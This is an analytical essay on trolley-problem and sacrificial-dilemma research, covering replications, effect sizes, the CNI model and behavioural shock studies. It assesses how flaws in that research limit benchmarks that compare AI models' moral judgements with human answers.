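To test the interaction, Bago and colleagues kept two of the 2009 trolley stories, the loop and the collision on the footbridge, and replaced the other two with the standard switch and footbridge cases. This removes the doubtful story about pushing a man out of the way, since the man in the standard footbridge case really is a means of stopping the trolley. But it also makes the study a less exact replication, and the four stories now differ in more than force and means, such as in the standard push being a famous example of a shocking act.

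The table below gives the size of the interaction in points on the nine-point scale. A value of −1.23 means personal force lowered ratings by 1.23 points more when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect.

| Stories and sample | Eastern | Southern | Western |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, all exclusions | +0.11 | −1.00 | −1.23 |
| Trolley, familiar people included | −0.85 | −1.39 | −1.17 |
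| Speedboat, all exclusions | −0.03 | +0.11 | −0.64 |
| Speedboat, familiar people included | +0.04 | −0.53 | −0.61 |

All four Western results passed the replication threshold, a Bayes factor of 10. In the Southern cluster, only the trolley result that included participants familiar with the dilemmas passed. With all exclusions applied, the Southern trolley result just missed the threshold at 9.4, but this is still fair evidence for the interaction. All four Eastern results were inconclusive, although the Eastern trolley result passed when the researchers excluded nobody.

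"Inconclusive" does not mean that the interaction is absent. None of the results fell below 1/10, the threshold for concluding that there is no effect. The samples were also small for this purpose, because an interaction compares four averages and each adds its own error. With equal groups, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

margin = 2 × spread of individual answers × √(4 ÷ people per group)

The standard deviation in this study was about 2.2 points. The Eastern trolley analysis had 323 people, or about 81 per group, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 1 point. The estimate of +0.11 is compatible with values from about −0.9 to +1.1. This range counts against an interaction as large as the Western one, but not against an interaction half as large. The Southern analysis had 690 people, which gives a margin of about 0.7 points.

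The researchers say in the paper's results section that they needed 1,800 people per cluster, which would have reduced the margin to 0.4. But in the methods section they give the requirement as 1,800 per story in each cluster, which comes to 7,200 per cluster. Even the Western sample of 2,971 fell short of 7,200, although it was large enough to detect the effect.

### Why the speedboat results were weaker

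The interaction in the Western cluster was about half as large for the speedboat stories as for the trolley stories. People may react less strongly to the speedboat stories, but the difference could also come from the order or the presentation, because everyone judged the speedboat stories second and only the trolley stories came with a drawing.

Confusion may also have weakened the effect outside the Western cluster. The speedboat stories were originally written for Americans, and 19% of Eastern and 12% of Southern participants found the material confusing, compared with 9% of Western ones. Benchmark builders who translate such stories should test whether people understand them before interpreting a weak effect as a cultural difference.

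Whatever the cause, the same interaction differed considerably in size between two sets of stories with the same structure, even among Western participants. A score that compares a model's effect size with a human one therefore needs human data on the same stories. The −1.23 from the trolley stories, for example, is the wrong baseline for stories about hospitals.

### Familiar and inattentive participants

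Bago and colleagues expected the effects to be weaker when they included people who already knew the trolley problem, but the interactions were generally about the same size or larger. In the Southern trolley data, the interaction explained 1.4% of the variation without these people and 2.6% with them. The basic effect of force shrank in some samples and grew in others.

Knowing the trolley problem might change how people respond to it, or people who know it may differ in other ways, such as education. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it gives little reason to exclude participants who already knew the problem, who made up more than half the sample.

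The researchers also compared the standard switch with the nearby trapdoor, to test whether people object more to harm used as a means when neither story involves force. Including inattentive people weakened this effect much more than including people familiar with the dilemmas. For the trolley, the Western effect was 0.70 with all exclusions, 0.64 with familiar people included, and 0.34 with nobody excluded. The corresponding Eastern effects were 0.41, 0.40 and 0.17.

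People who have misread a story give answers that have little to do with it, which makes any real difference look smaller. A benchmark builder who skips attention checks will tend to underestimate human effects, and could then wrongly conclude that a model exaggerates them. Bago and colleagues say that strict exclusions may be unnecessary, which is reasonable when testing whether an effect exists. But a benchmark that scores the size of an effect still needs to check that its participants understood the story.

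### Means and side effects without a push

Comparing the switch and trapdoor cases does not cleanly test the distinction between means and side effects. Opening the trapdoor drops a man onto the tracks, and Greene and colleagues suspect that this additional harm lowers the ratings. The two stories also came from different parts of the project, so participants were not randomly assigned to read one or the other.

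The pair of loop stories makes a better comparison. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, list four studies that asked whether diverting the trolley was permissible:

| Study | His body stops the trolley | An object behind him stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail | 48% | 62% |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% |
| Zimmerman | 89% | 89% |
| May | 77% | 77% |

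The first two studies found a clear difference, but the other two found none. Greene and colleagues, who also found none, attribute the earlier result to the wording of those first studies. In the version where the man's body stops the trolley, the text described him as a "heavy object", which may have put people off for reasons unrelated to the distinction.

Feltz and May ran a meta-analysis of 101 studies, some of them unpublished, with 24,058 participants. Overall, people judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. When different people judged the two kinds of case, the average difference was 0.99 standard deviations in studies with personal contact and 0.41 in studies without it. When the same people judged both, the differences were 0.71 and 0.24. The researchers found no sign that missing studies had inflated the results.

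The larger figures combine the effect of means with the effect of contact, and usually of force. This is because Feltz and May counted a study as involving contact if the agent touched the victim in the means story but not in the side-effect story, as in the footbridge and switch cases. Adding a typical force effect of 0.4 to the 0.41 from studies without contact gives about 0.8, which is within the margin of error around 0.99. The meta-analysis is therefore consistent with an interaction but doesn't provide much evidence for one.

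The smaller figures are the appropriate estimates for the distinction itself. They are uncertain (the 95% interval for 0.41 runs from 0.02 to 0.80), but there does seem to be an effect. In studies with yes or no answers and no contact, the odds of approval were about 2.2 times as high when the harm was a side effect as when it was a means. If 60% of people approve of a harm as a means, about 77% would approve of the same harm as a side effect. Awad and colleagues' figures of 72% for the loop and 81% for the switch suggest a somewhat smaller difference.

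The effect does not require violence, since some studies found it in stories about damaged property, such as destroying one rare book to save five others from spilled bleach. There were too few such studies for Feltz and May to tell whether the effect differs between kinds of wrong.

An average can conceal disagreement between people. If personal force has an effect of 1 on half the population's judgments and 0 on the other half's, the average effect is 0.5. A model with an effect of 0.5 would match that average but wouldn't judge the way either half does. The spread of individual answers would reveal the disagreement, provided each person judged enough stories with and without personal force.

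### Other features that change people's answers

A systematic review of 53 articles, based on a 2018 literature search, covered more than force and means. It identified 36 features of a story or its setting that had changed people's answers to sacrificial dilemmas, including stress, the language of the story and the order of the cases. The average effect was moderate (g = 0.36 without outliers). Eight articles that compared the push with the switch gave a similar average of 0.40.

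These averages are probably too high. The review included only peer-reviewed articles, almost all the effects in them were significant, and a statistical test suggested that studies with weaker results were missing. Its average for features that should help or hinder controlled reasoning was 0.35, whereas the later meta-analysis of 68 studies found only 0.06 for attempts to make people deliberate more or less. The two analyses covered different experiments, but a gap that large is a reason not to rely on the review's effect sizes.

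The review is more useful as a list of factors to keep constant. For example, people are less likely to approve of hitting the switch if they have just considered the push. A benchmark that gives people both cases in one sitting, but gives them to a model in separate conversations, may create a difference unrelated to moral judgement. The review also found that 37 of the 53 articles reported effects only for certain dilemmas, usually those with direct harm, so a factor that changes answers to the footbridge case may not change answers to the switch case.

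### What a benchmark can expect of people

The best approach is to measure how personal force affects people's judgments of the benchmark's own stories. If different people read each version, an 80% chance of detecting a force effect of 0.4 requires about 100 people per version, and an effect of 0.3 requires about 175. Twenty-five people judged each MoCa story, and with that many per version, a comparison of two stories would detect an effect of 0.4 less than a third of the time.

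A benchmark builder who can't collect that much data can still use the published results to set expectations. The direction of an effect is safer to score than its size, and the interaction is safe to score only against Western participants.

| Change in the story | What people do | Rough size | Populations | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a man instead of hitting a switch | Approve less | 30 percentage points | Web volunteers in 42 countries | Standard footbridge and switch cases |
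| Adding personal force when the harm is a means | Give lower ratings | d of 0.3 to 0.5 | Mostly young, educated people in all three clusters | Pole and trapdoor; oar and sudden acceleration |
| Pushing with hands instead of a pole or oar | Show no reliable difference | Near zero | Americans, with similar results in the 45-country study | Footbridge and speedboat |
| Making the harm a means, without contact | Judge it more harshly on average | About 0.4 between groups; 0.2 when the same people judge both | Mixed samples, mostly Western | Varied, but some pairs show no difference |
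| Adding personal force to a means rather than a side effect | Lower their ratings by more | 1.2 points out of 9 for the trolley; 0.6 for the speedboat | Western; probably Southern for the trolley; unresolved for Eastern | One set of four stories in each setting |

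## Checking what sacrificial dilemmas measure

People object more to pushing someone to their death to save others than to dropping them through a trapdoor, and the replication in 45 countries leaves little doubt that new participants would respond the same way. But this consistency doesn't establish what the dilemmas measure. The answers may reveal little about how people judge ordinary moral problems, how much they care about others, or what they would do if the victims were real.

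### Realism and seriousness

In 2014 the psychologist Christopher Bauman and three colleagues questioned the external validity of trolley problems, meaning how far their results extend to other situations. They argued that people find the stories amusing rather than sobering, and that the stories neither resemble real moral situations nor set off the same mental processes.

Amusement matters because someone enjoying a puzzle may not think of the man on the bridge as a person about to die. This is a particular worry for baselines taken from games. The votes that Ding and colleagues compared with models' answers come from a site full of silly trolley cases, and we cannot tell from a vote count which votes were considered judgements and which were jokes.

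Lack of realism is less damaging in itself, because people also give the usual pattern of answers in dilemmas without trolleys or deaths. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* reports this pattern in an experiment with stories structured like the switch and footbridge cases, except that the victims lost a job, income or property.

The claim about mental processes is harder to dismiss. People usually make moral judgements quickly and about familiar things, and an extreme case may lead them to reason differently. A builder who wants to measure everyday moral judgement can use more realistic cases. For example, *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* adapts 13 dilemmas from historical events, including whether to quit a job in a laboratory that tests on animals and whether to buy stolen financial records to convict tax evaders. This gives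 up some control, because people already have opinions about animal testing and tax evasion.

### Accepting harm and caring about the greater good

Kahane objects to how the word "utilitarian" is used, and the objection would apply even to a perfectly realistic dilemma. Utilitarians believe that everyone's welfare counts equally. This sometimes commits them to harming one person to save several, but also to giving up much of what they have for strangers. Sacrificial dilemmas test only the willingness to harm, which may not come from concern for the people saved.

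In four studies reported in 2015, Kahane and his colleagues found that people who accepted the sacrifice more often scored higher on psychopathic traits, gave less money to charity and identified less with humanity as a whole. They were no more likely than others to give characteristically utilitarian answers about helping distant people in need.

The team later published the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which measures the two parts of utilitarianism separately. People rate how much they agree with nine statements. Four concern instrumental harm, such as whether it is right to harm an innocent person when that is necessary to help several others. Five concern impartial beneficence, such as whether one must give up a leg if nothing else will save a stranger's life.

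Bago and colleagues gave this scale to participants in their 45-country replication. Acceptance of the sacrifice correlated at 0.40 to 0.45 with instrumental harm, but at only 0.05 to 0.20 with impartial beneficence. The square of a correlation is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so acceptance shared 16% to 20% of its variation with instrumental harm and at most 4% with impartial beneficence. The correlations with instrumental harm are higher partly because the statements measuring it are close to being sacrificial dilemmas in general terms, but that doesn't explain why the correlations with impartial beneficence are so low. A model's acceptance of many sacrifices is therefore weak evidence of concern for the greater good, at least if its answers mean what people's do.

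Dillon Plunkett and Greene (2019) reject this conclusion, citing work by Paul Conway and others, including Greene, which found that in healthy people, utilitarian judgements also reflect concern for others. The same work included 273 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. According to The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, those who called themselves consequentialists endorsed sacrificial harm more often than those who favoured deontology or virtue ethics. So the answers do reflect the moral outlook of people who have worked one out. Most people who supply a human baseline have not, so their endorsement of sacrificial harm is weaker evidence of such an outlook.

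### Process dissociation and the CNI model

Psychologists have developed two methods for separating these influences. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) use the finding that people high in psychopathy accept more sacrifices to explain the problem. An ordinary dilemma can't show whether such people care more about outcomes or less about harm, because choosing the better outcome always means breaking the rule against harm. It also always requires action, so someone who dislikes intervening in anything will look like a deontologist.

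Conway and Bertram Gawronski introduced process dissociation in 2013 to deal with the conflict between outcomes and rules. It adds stories in which the same sort of harm would not produce a greater good. People who reject harm only in the added stories are responding to outcomes, unlike people who reject it in every story.

The CNI model also accounts for action by adding stories in which a moral norm calls for it. The model estimates sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Each dilemma comes in four versions. In one set, the reader is the director of a hospital where a foreign student has caught a contagious virus.

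| | Acting does more good than harm | Acting does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| A norm forbids the act | Give the student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and old people | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps |
| A norm calls for the act | Take her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading stomach cramps | Take her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus |

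Only the top left cell is a standard sacrificial dilemma. The model represents every answer as the result of a short sequence of steps. The answer follows the consequences with probability C. Otherwise, it follows the norm with probability N. If it follows neither, the person refrains from acting with probability I.

Suppose a group acts in 36% of the top left cases, 16% of the top right, 76% of the bottom left and 56% of the bottom right. (These figures are invented.) Changing the consequences shifts the answers by the same amount in both rows:

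C = 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.76 − 0.56 = 0.20

Changing the norm shifts them by 0.40. Since the norm can affect only the answers that consequences have not already settled, one divides by what is left:

N = (0.76 − 0.36) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.50

In the top right cell, both the consequences and the norm count against acting, so the 16% who act must belong to the remaining 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40 of answers. That gives:

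I = 1 − (0.16 ÷ 0.40) = 0.60

Any value of I above 0.5 indicates a preference for inaction. Real data never fit exactly, so researchers look for the three values that best reproduce all four percentages.

Process dissociation would use only the top row. Its estimate of sensitivity to outcomes would also be 0.20, but its estimate of the deontological inclination would be 0.64 ÷ 0.80 = 0.80, where 0.64 is the share who refuse in the standard dilemma. The CNI model separates this 0.80 into a moderate respect for norms and some reluctance to act.

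An AI model that acts in 36% of cases in every cell would get C = 0, N = 0 and I = 0.64, since neither consequences nor norms affect how often it acts. On standard dilemmas alone, it would match the human group exactly.

### What the CNI model has found, and its critics

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies that used the model, with 16,532 participants. People high in psychopathy were less sensitive to both consequences and norms, so a strong concern for outcomes does not explain their readiness to sacrifice someone. People who endorsed instrumental harm on the Oxford scale were less sensitive to norms and less inclined to inaction, but were not shown to differ in sensitivity to consequences. Both findings support Kahane. However, impartial beneficence had no established link with sensitivity to consequences either, so C should not be relabelled "concern for the greater good".

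Answers to the standard cases also seem to reflect these tendencies in different proportions. Among 702 Polish participants, sensitivity to consequences was more closely related to answers in the switch case, while sensitivity to norms was more closely related to answers in the footbridge case. A preference for inaction was related only to footbridge answers. A score that pools the two cases therefore combines answers that measure somewhat different things.

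The wording of the question matters too. When researchers asked people what they would do rather than what is acceptable, norms had less influence (r = −0.15) and the preference for inaction was stronger (r = 0.22). These effects push answers to a standard dilemma in opposite directions, so switching a benchmark from one question to the other could change what it measures without changing the percentages.

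The main weakness of process dissociation is that harm in its stories always comes from acting, so its deontological score includes any general reluctance to act. The CNI model was meant to fix this by measuring people's preference for inaction separately, but that preference is hard to measure reliably. When the same people took the test a month apart, their scores correlated at 0.81 for sensitivity to consequences (C) and 0.84 for sensitivity to norms (N), but only at 0.41 for preference for inaction (I).

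Critics have also found that participants often disagree with the researchers about which versions of a dilemma have benefits that outweigh the harms, or about what the norms require. Gawronski and Ng reply that the scores describe whether answers conform to a rule, not whether people had the rule in mind. This position is consistent, but it means the scores measure less than their names suggest. For example, someone who thinks the quarantine risk is tiny and answers accordingly may be scored as insensitive to consequences.

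Quinlan and Cohen's more basic criticism is that both methods assume each inclination always leads to a particular answer, fixed in advance. If a person weighs the consequences carefully but makes a mistake, the calculation records a weaker concern for consequences. Neither method can therefore test whether people reason in these ways. This is a serious problem for theories of moral thinking, but less so for a benchmark meant only to describe which changes in a story affect the answers.

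### The mouse-shock study

Researchers can directly test what an answer measures by checking whether it predicts what the same person does when something is at stake. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, asked Belgian students to rate how morally appropriate the sacrifice was in ten hypothetical dilemmas, using a five-point scale. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came one at a time to a laboratory containing two cages connected to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told each student that in 20 seconds five mice would receive a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to a single mouse instead. The machine delivered no shocks. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse dilemma and said whether they would press the button.

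In the hypothetical version, 34% declined to press, compared with 16% of those who faced real mice. The ratings predicted what students said they would do, but the link to what they did was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the rating scale multiplied the odds of pressing by 2.14 in the hypothetical version and by 1.35 in the real one (p = 0.41). Starting from the observed rates, one more point would raise the share who pressed from 66% to about 81% in the hypothetical version and from 84% to about 88% in the real one.

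When faced with the real choice, students who had approved more of the hypothetical sacrifices pressed the button sooner, felt less doubt and were less uncomfortable. Need for cognition (the enjoyment of effortful thought), empathy and psychopathy did not predict who pressed, although all three had correlated with the hypothetical ratings.

The higher rate of pressing is a problem for dual-process theory, because real animals should provoke more emotion than imaginary ones and so produce more refusals. Bostyn and his co-authors concluded that students who pressed did so out of genuine concern for the greater good, but that goes beyond the evidence. They cite an earlier experiment in which people were also more willing to hurt others for money when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical, so perhaps people overstate their reluctance to harm, whatever the reason for the harm.

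Some students also doubted the set-up. On average they were 55% sure that no shocks would follow. Only 12 were completely sure, though, and excluding them did not change the results.

### Objections to the mouse study

In the most important of several commentaries in the same journal, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not establish that the groups differ. They combined the data and found no significant difference between the real and hypothetical groups in how well the ratings predicted choices (p = 0.32). A Bayes factor of 3.47 favoured no difference, but the study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference.

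Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the comparison was badly underpowered. They argued that their own Bayesian calculation slightly favoured a weaker link with real behaviour, but conceded that neither calculation was conclusive.

The students had rated the sacrifice and the refusal separately, and Plunkett and Greene objected that a choice between the two should depend on the difference between the ratings. This difference predicted real choices somewhat better, with odds multiplied by 1.56 per point (p = 0.077), but the Bayes factor was almost exactly neutral. Bostyn and Roets replied that subtracting one rating from the other assumes that both vary equally and matter equally, and a test of the data had rejected equal variation. Either way, the result is too uncertain to be evidence for or against a link.

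According to Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), the study did not answer its own question, because students only reported or made a choice about the mice and nobody gave a moral judgement. Another possible problem is that the students who faced real mice had rated the dilemmas at least a week before, while the others went on to the mouse question after finishing their ratings. The delay alone may make ratings a worse predictor of the choice.

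The study is therefore fair evidence that more people act when the choice is real, which agrees with experiments in virtual reality, but it does little to show that hypothetical answers are unrelated to behavior. Bostyn and a larger team published a replication in 2025, and *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the results of this work with mice as mixed.

### Real shocks to people

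Bostyn's group then replaced the mice with people. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), published in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, reported two studies with 794 participants in total. *Beyond Hypotheticals*, an earlier version of the paper, put the number in the first study at 438.

Bostyn describes the procedure in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*. Participants answered a set of hypothetical dilemmas and came to the laboratory two weeks later, where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant redirected it to the third by walking up to that person and pressing a button on their shoulder. The three were working with the researchers, but the shocks were real.

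This time, people's hypothetical answers did predict their choices. The paper calls the relationship moderate, while Bostyn's own account calls it "only very modest". The study is better evidence than the mouse study because the sample was much larger and the victims were human. A benchmark builder can cite it to show that hypothetical answers are somewhat informative about conduct, but not to justify predicting what an individual will do.

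The first study also varied how close participants were to the people they might harm, and this had no significant effect on their choices. Nobody has tested personal force itself in this set-up, so the result is not a failure to replicate its effect. Electricity causes the pain however near the participant stands, and pressing a button on someone's shoulder does not itself hurt them. The result agrees with the 2009 footbridge experiment, in which neither distance nor touch made a significant difference to people's judgements.

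After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mainly to spread the pain fairly. Bostyn adds that knowing a person's first decision revealed nothing about the second. This may seem to conflict with two-thirds of people repeating themselves, but it need not. If 79% of people redirected the shock each time, and the two choices were completely unrelated, about a third would still switch:

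2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33

The second choice was a different moral problem because one side had already suffered and the other had not, so the switching does not mean that people answered at random. A benchmark that presents every dilemma in isolation leaves out this kind of consideration.

People also gave a wider range of reasons than the labels "utilitarian" and "deontological" cover. Some wanted to reduce the total pain and some refused to cause any, but others preferred to leave the matter to fate or thought suffering is easier to bear in company. Someone with that last view might let two people be shocked to be kind. This supports Quinlan and Cohen's complaint that researchers infer people's reasoning from their choices.

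### Money and dishonesty

Dickinson tested whether hypothetical answers predict choices years later. He recruited 301 people who had judged ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier and gave them 15 new ones, in which the trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had consistently minimised deaths in the old dilemmas were more likely to minimise lost bonuses in every new dilemma where the two tracks differed (one-tailed p = 0.003).

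The four-year link is impressive, but it may reflect how carefully people answer rather than their moral views. Many of the 15 cases had a plainly better option, such as pulling the lever to save one bonus when the side track was empty. Someone who answers carelessly will get a few of these wrong in any year. When Dickinson counted only the cases with bonuses on both tracks, the evidence for the link was weaker (p = 0.058). Carelessness would also fit another result, that the personal trait that best predicted people's choices was their score on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers.

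Gawronski and Ng describe a test of whether the separate CNI scores predict cheating. Participants predicted 70 coin tosses and reported their successes. They could lie without detection, but a group that reported far more than 35 successes each was probably cheating. In one study the best performers won $50, and in another every success earned ten cents for charity. People more sensitive to norms cheated less in both. Those more sensitive to consequences did not cheat more for charity, although the researchers had predicted they would. Part of a person's pattern of answers may therefore predict honesty even when the overall rate of utilitarian answers predicts little.

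### Dilemmas as tests and as probes

LaCroix would object to dilemma benchmarks even if hypothetical answers predicted behaviour perfectly. He argues that using a philosophical thought experiment to validate a machine is a category mistake. Philosophers invent dilemmas to find out which principles can account for our intuitions. A dilemma is useful for this precisely when the right answer is in dispute, but a validation test requires answers that are already settled.

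This objection is decisive against presenting a dilemma score as proof that a machine is moral, but LaCroix himself accepts that dilemmas have legitimate uses in machine ethics. A benchmark presented only as a measure of agreement with people involves no category mistake.

Plunkett and Greene offer the best defence of the dilemmas. They think many critics misunderstand what the dilemmas are for, and they compare trolley cases to the flashing checkerboards that vision researchers use. Nobody encounters these patterns in daily life, but their high contrast produces a clear response that helps researchers separate one process from another. In their view, criticising trolley cases for failing to predict behaviour is like criticising the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal, for failing to measure eyesight. Even if everyone approved of the switch and rejected the push, leaving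 no individual differences to predict, researchers would still need to explain why people judge the two cases differently.

This answers much of the criticism about realism and behaviour, at least for research on how people think. It is less useful for ranking AI models, because how strongly a person sees a visual illusion does not measure how good their eyesight is. Plunkett and Greene say that trolley dilemmas are not best understood as "moral personality tests", but ranking models by their agreement with people on these dilemmas treats them much like such tests. Their defence applies far better to comparing a model's answers to matched stories, for example to see whether adding personal force changes its answer in the same direction as it changes people's.

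## Working out how much of the weakness reaches the benchmark score

A flaw in a finding about people lowers the value of a benchmark score only if the score, or the name its builders give it, depends on the part that failed. For example, the failure of the 2001 reaction-time result does not affect a score based on yes and no answers, but it matters to anyone who describes a model's agreement with people as "human-like moral reasoning".

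### Which faults reach which scores

The table lists the ways a finding can prove weak and how each affects a benchmark score. It leaves out labels derived from a moral theory because they don't depend on such findings.

| Fault in the finding | Majority answers | Effect of a factor | Questionnaire profile | Claim of "human-like reasoning" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A theory about brain areas or thinking speed fails | No effect | No effect | No effect | Loses the theory's support |
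| The result does not return with new people | No effect, if the answers themselves are sound | Models earn credit for matching noise | The profile has no stable meaning | Loses this piece of evidence |
| The result holds only in some populations | Score depends on who answered | Size, and perhaps direction, depends on who answered | Profiles are comparable only within those populations | Applies only to those populations |
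| The result holds only for some stories or items | No effect on those stories, but the score may not carry over to others | The average may describe few of the stories | A few items may drive the total | Applies only to those stories |
| The result is real but means something else | No effect | Right number, wrong name | Right number, wrong name | May be false even if every answer matches |

Most of the problems with dual-process theory are in the top row, so they have very little effect on a benchmark that scores models on majority answers. The effect of personal force has replicated, though its interaction with harm as a means may hold only in some populations.

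The replication problems affect the right-hand column most. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2027) distinguishes three claims that researchers make about a model: that it gives certain answers, that those answers match human data, and that the processes behind them tell us something about human thought. Each claim requires all the evidence for the previous one, plus more. Majority answers can support the second claim, at least for the stories in the benchmark, but they can't support the third, because a model may reach the same answer by a different process. Dual-process theory also no longer provides a dependable description of human moral reasoning to compare a model with.

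Some researchers compare reasons as well as answers. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) uses reworked items from ETHICS to measure separately whether people and models give the same judgement and whether they offer similar grounds for it. The distinction is useful because two people may both refuse to smother the crying baby, one because killing is wrong and the other because the soldiers would probably find the group anyway. But the reason a person or model states is not always what produced the answer, so the paper sensibly treats similar reasons as a descriptive finding, not as proof that people and models reach their answers by the same process.

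### Noise in a story's label

Majority answers depend on how many people answered, even if they may not depend on psychological theory. MoCa's labels come from 25 people per story, all from the US or Britain. A story is labeled "yes" if at least 16 of them answer yes, and "no" if nine or fewer do.

Suppose a builder draws the 25 people at random from a large population. The table shows how often a story would get each label, given the share of the population that would say yes.

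| True share saying yes | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "ambiguous" | Labelled "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5% | 77% | 11.5% |
| 65% | 63% | 37% | Under 1% |
| 80% | 98% | 2% | Almost never |

A story that divides people evenly gets a "yes" or "no" label about 23% of the time. A story with 65% support should get a "yes" label, but does so only 63% of the time.

These errors limit how well any model can do. If half the stories in a benchmark had 50% support and half had 65%, a model that gave every story its true label would agree with the benchmark's labels on 77% of the first half and 63% of the second, for a score of 70%. Someone who assumed a perfect score was 100% would wrongly conclude that the model mislabeled three stories in ten.

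This kind of noise doesn't explain MoCa's low scores, since the best model agreed with people on only 42% of the moral stories. It matters more when two good models' scores are a few points apart. It affects stories with lopsided majorities much less, as the bottom row shows. With 100 people per story, an evenly divided story would get the wrong label only about 4% of the time, and a story with 65% support would get the right label about 83% of the time.

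### Effects estimated from a few dozen stories

Asking more people improves the estimate of a factor's effect much less, because the stories are a sample too. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) illustrates this with a thought experiment that the psychologist Herbert Clark used in 1973. Even if people spell nouns and verbs equally well, an experimenter who happens to pick easy nouns can "prove" that nouns are easier to spell, and one who happens to pick easy verbs can "prove" the opposite, however many people take part.

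The same thing can happen with MoCa's average marginal component effects (AMCEs), which compare average approval in two sets of stories. As an illustration, suppose that 31 stories involve personal force and 31 do not, which is the most even split possible with MoCa's 62. Suppose also that approval varies from story to story within each set, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If the average were 60%, about two-thirds of the stories would then fall between 35% and 85%. The 95% margin of error is:

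margin = 1.96 × 0.25 × √(1/31 + 1/31) ≈ 0.12

This calculation assumes that the builder knows each story's true level of approval, so having more people answer cannot bring the margin below 0.12. With 25 people per story, the margin is about 0.13. Even with a margin of 0.12, an estimated effect of −0.10 would be compatible with a true effect anywhere from −0.22 to +0.02.

MoCa's actual story counts are less favourable. In a side experiment, Nie and colleagues had models identify the factors in each story and reported how common each answer was. Their percentages imply that 24 stories involved personal force and 24 did not, and that harm was a means in 30 stories and a side effect in 18. For the target of the act, the percentages fit only if there were about ten stories, split six to four. With the same assumed spread, the margins would be about 0.14 for personal force, 0.15 for means versus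 side effect, and 0.32 for the target of the act. The size of that last margin may help explain why GPT-4 seemed to lean one way on the target of the act but had an interval that included zero.

Margins like these are large compared with the effects. Moore and colleagues found that physically direct harm lowered approval by about 10 to 12 points. If the true effect were 10 points and the margin 14 points, a benchmark would detect the effect in people only about 28% of the time, and its estimate would be in the wrong direction about 8% of the time.

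Whether this error matters depends on the claim. If a model gives every story the same probability of "yes" as people do, its AMCE will equal the human one, because any peculiarity of the stories affects both figures equally. So if the builder claims only that the model and people respond alike to these 62 stories, the relevant error comes from sampling people, and is about 0.04 with 25 people per story. The margin of 0.12 applies when the builder claims that the model responds to personal force as people do, because that claim extends to stories nobody has tested.

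The model's answers are also a sample. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that treating a single output as typical of a model is the same mistake as treating a few words as typical of all nouns. An analysis that ignores one source of variation will attribute it to something else, which can make an effect look larger than it is.

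### Stories that differ in several ways at once

Too few stories make an AMCE imprecise, but an unbalanced set of stories can make it wrong on average. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines an AMCE as the effect of changing one feature while holding the others fixed, averaged over those other features. Subtracting the average for stories without the feature from the average for stories with it gives the same answer if the features were combined at random. A computer combined the features for the Moral Machine, but for MoCa the psychologists who wrote the stories did.

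*Moral judgment reloaded* (Christensen, Flexas and colleagues, 2014), a main source of the stories, describes its composition, so we can check how bad the problem is. It revised 46 dilemmas from earlier studies, including versions of Greene's. Harm was a means in 16 of the 23 personal dilemmas but in only 12 of the 23 impersonal ones. The imbalance was worse in the older set by Moore and colleagues that the paper started from, where harm was a means in all of the personal dilemmas and half of the impersonal ones.

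Suppose that using harm as a means lowers approval by 17 points, which is roughly what Feltz and May's odds imply when 60% approve of a harm as a means. Suppose also that personal force has no effect at all. The imbalance alone would then produce these apparent effects of force:

revised set: (16/23 − 12/23) × (−0.17) ≈ −0.03

older set: (1 − 1/2) × (−0.17) ≈ −0.09

Simply comparing averages in the older set could therefore produce most of the 10-point effect that Moore and colleagues reported, although their own figure came from comparing two endings of the same story. The revised set produces much less, so the problem is real but fairly small for this pair of factors.

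MoCa seems to have inherited the better set of stories. Its counts for personal force, means, avoidable harm and self-benefit are exactly what adding two stories to Christensen's 46 would produce. If so, one paper supplied nearly all the stories with these labels in the moral half of MoCa. Nie and colleagues' argument that the factors should be close to random because the stories come from many papers then does not work for that half. The better defence is that Christensen and colleagues deliberately tried to balance the factors.

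Comparing the averages of two mismatched sets is also what went wrong in the 2001 reaction-time analysis, where a few one-sided stories distorted the result. Christensen and colleagues suspect that differences in wording may have contributed to the emotional findings too, and they found several flaws in the older stories:

- In a story about a nuclear plant, the player is an inspector who suspects that the plant has broken safety rules, and the person to be pushed into the fuel rods is its foreman. He seems partly to blame, which makes him easier to sacrifice than an innocent stranger.
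- In another story, the potential victim is a researcher who comes across as greedy.
- Some dilemmas used the word "kill" where others used "save", and people are more willing to act when they read "save".
- Two stories promised that nobody would ever find out.

None of these flaws affects a majority score. If 70% of people would push the foreman, 70% is the correct human answer to that story. But a benchmark that compares personal with impersonal stories would count the foreman's apparent guilt as part of the effect of personal force.

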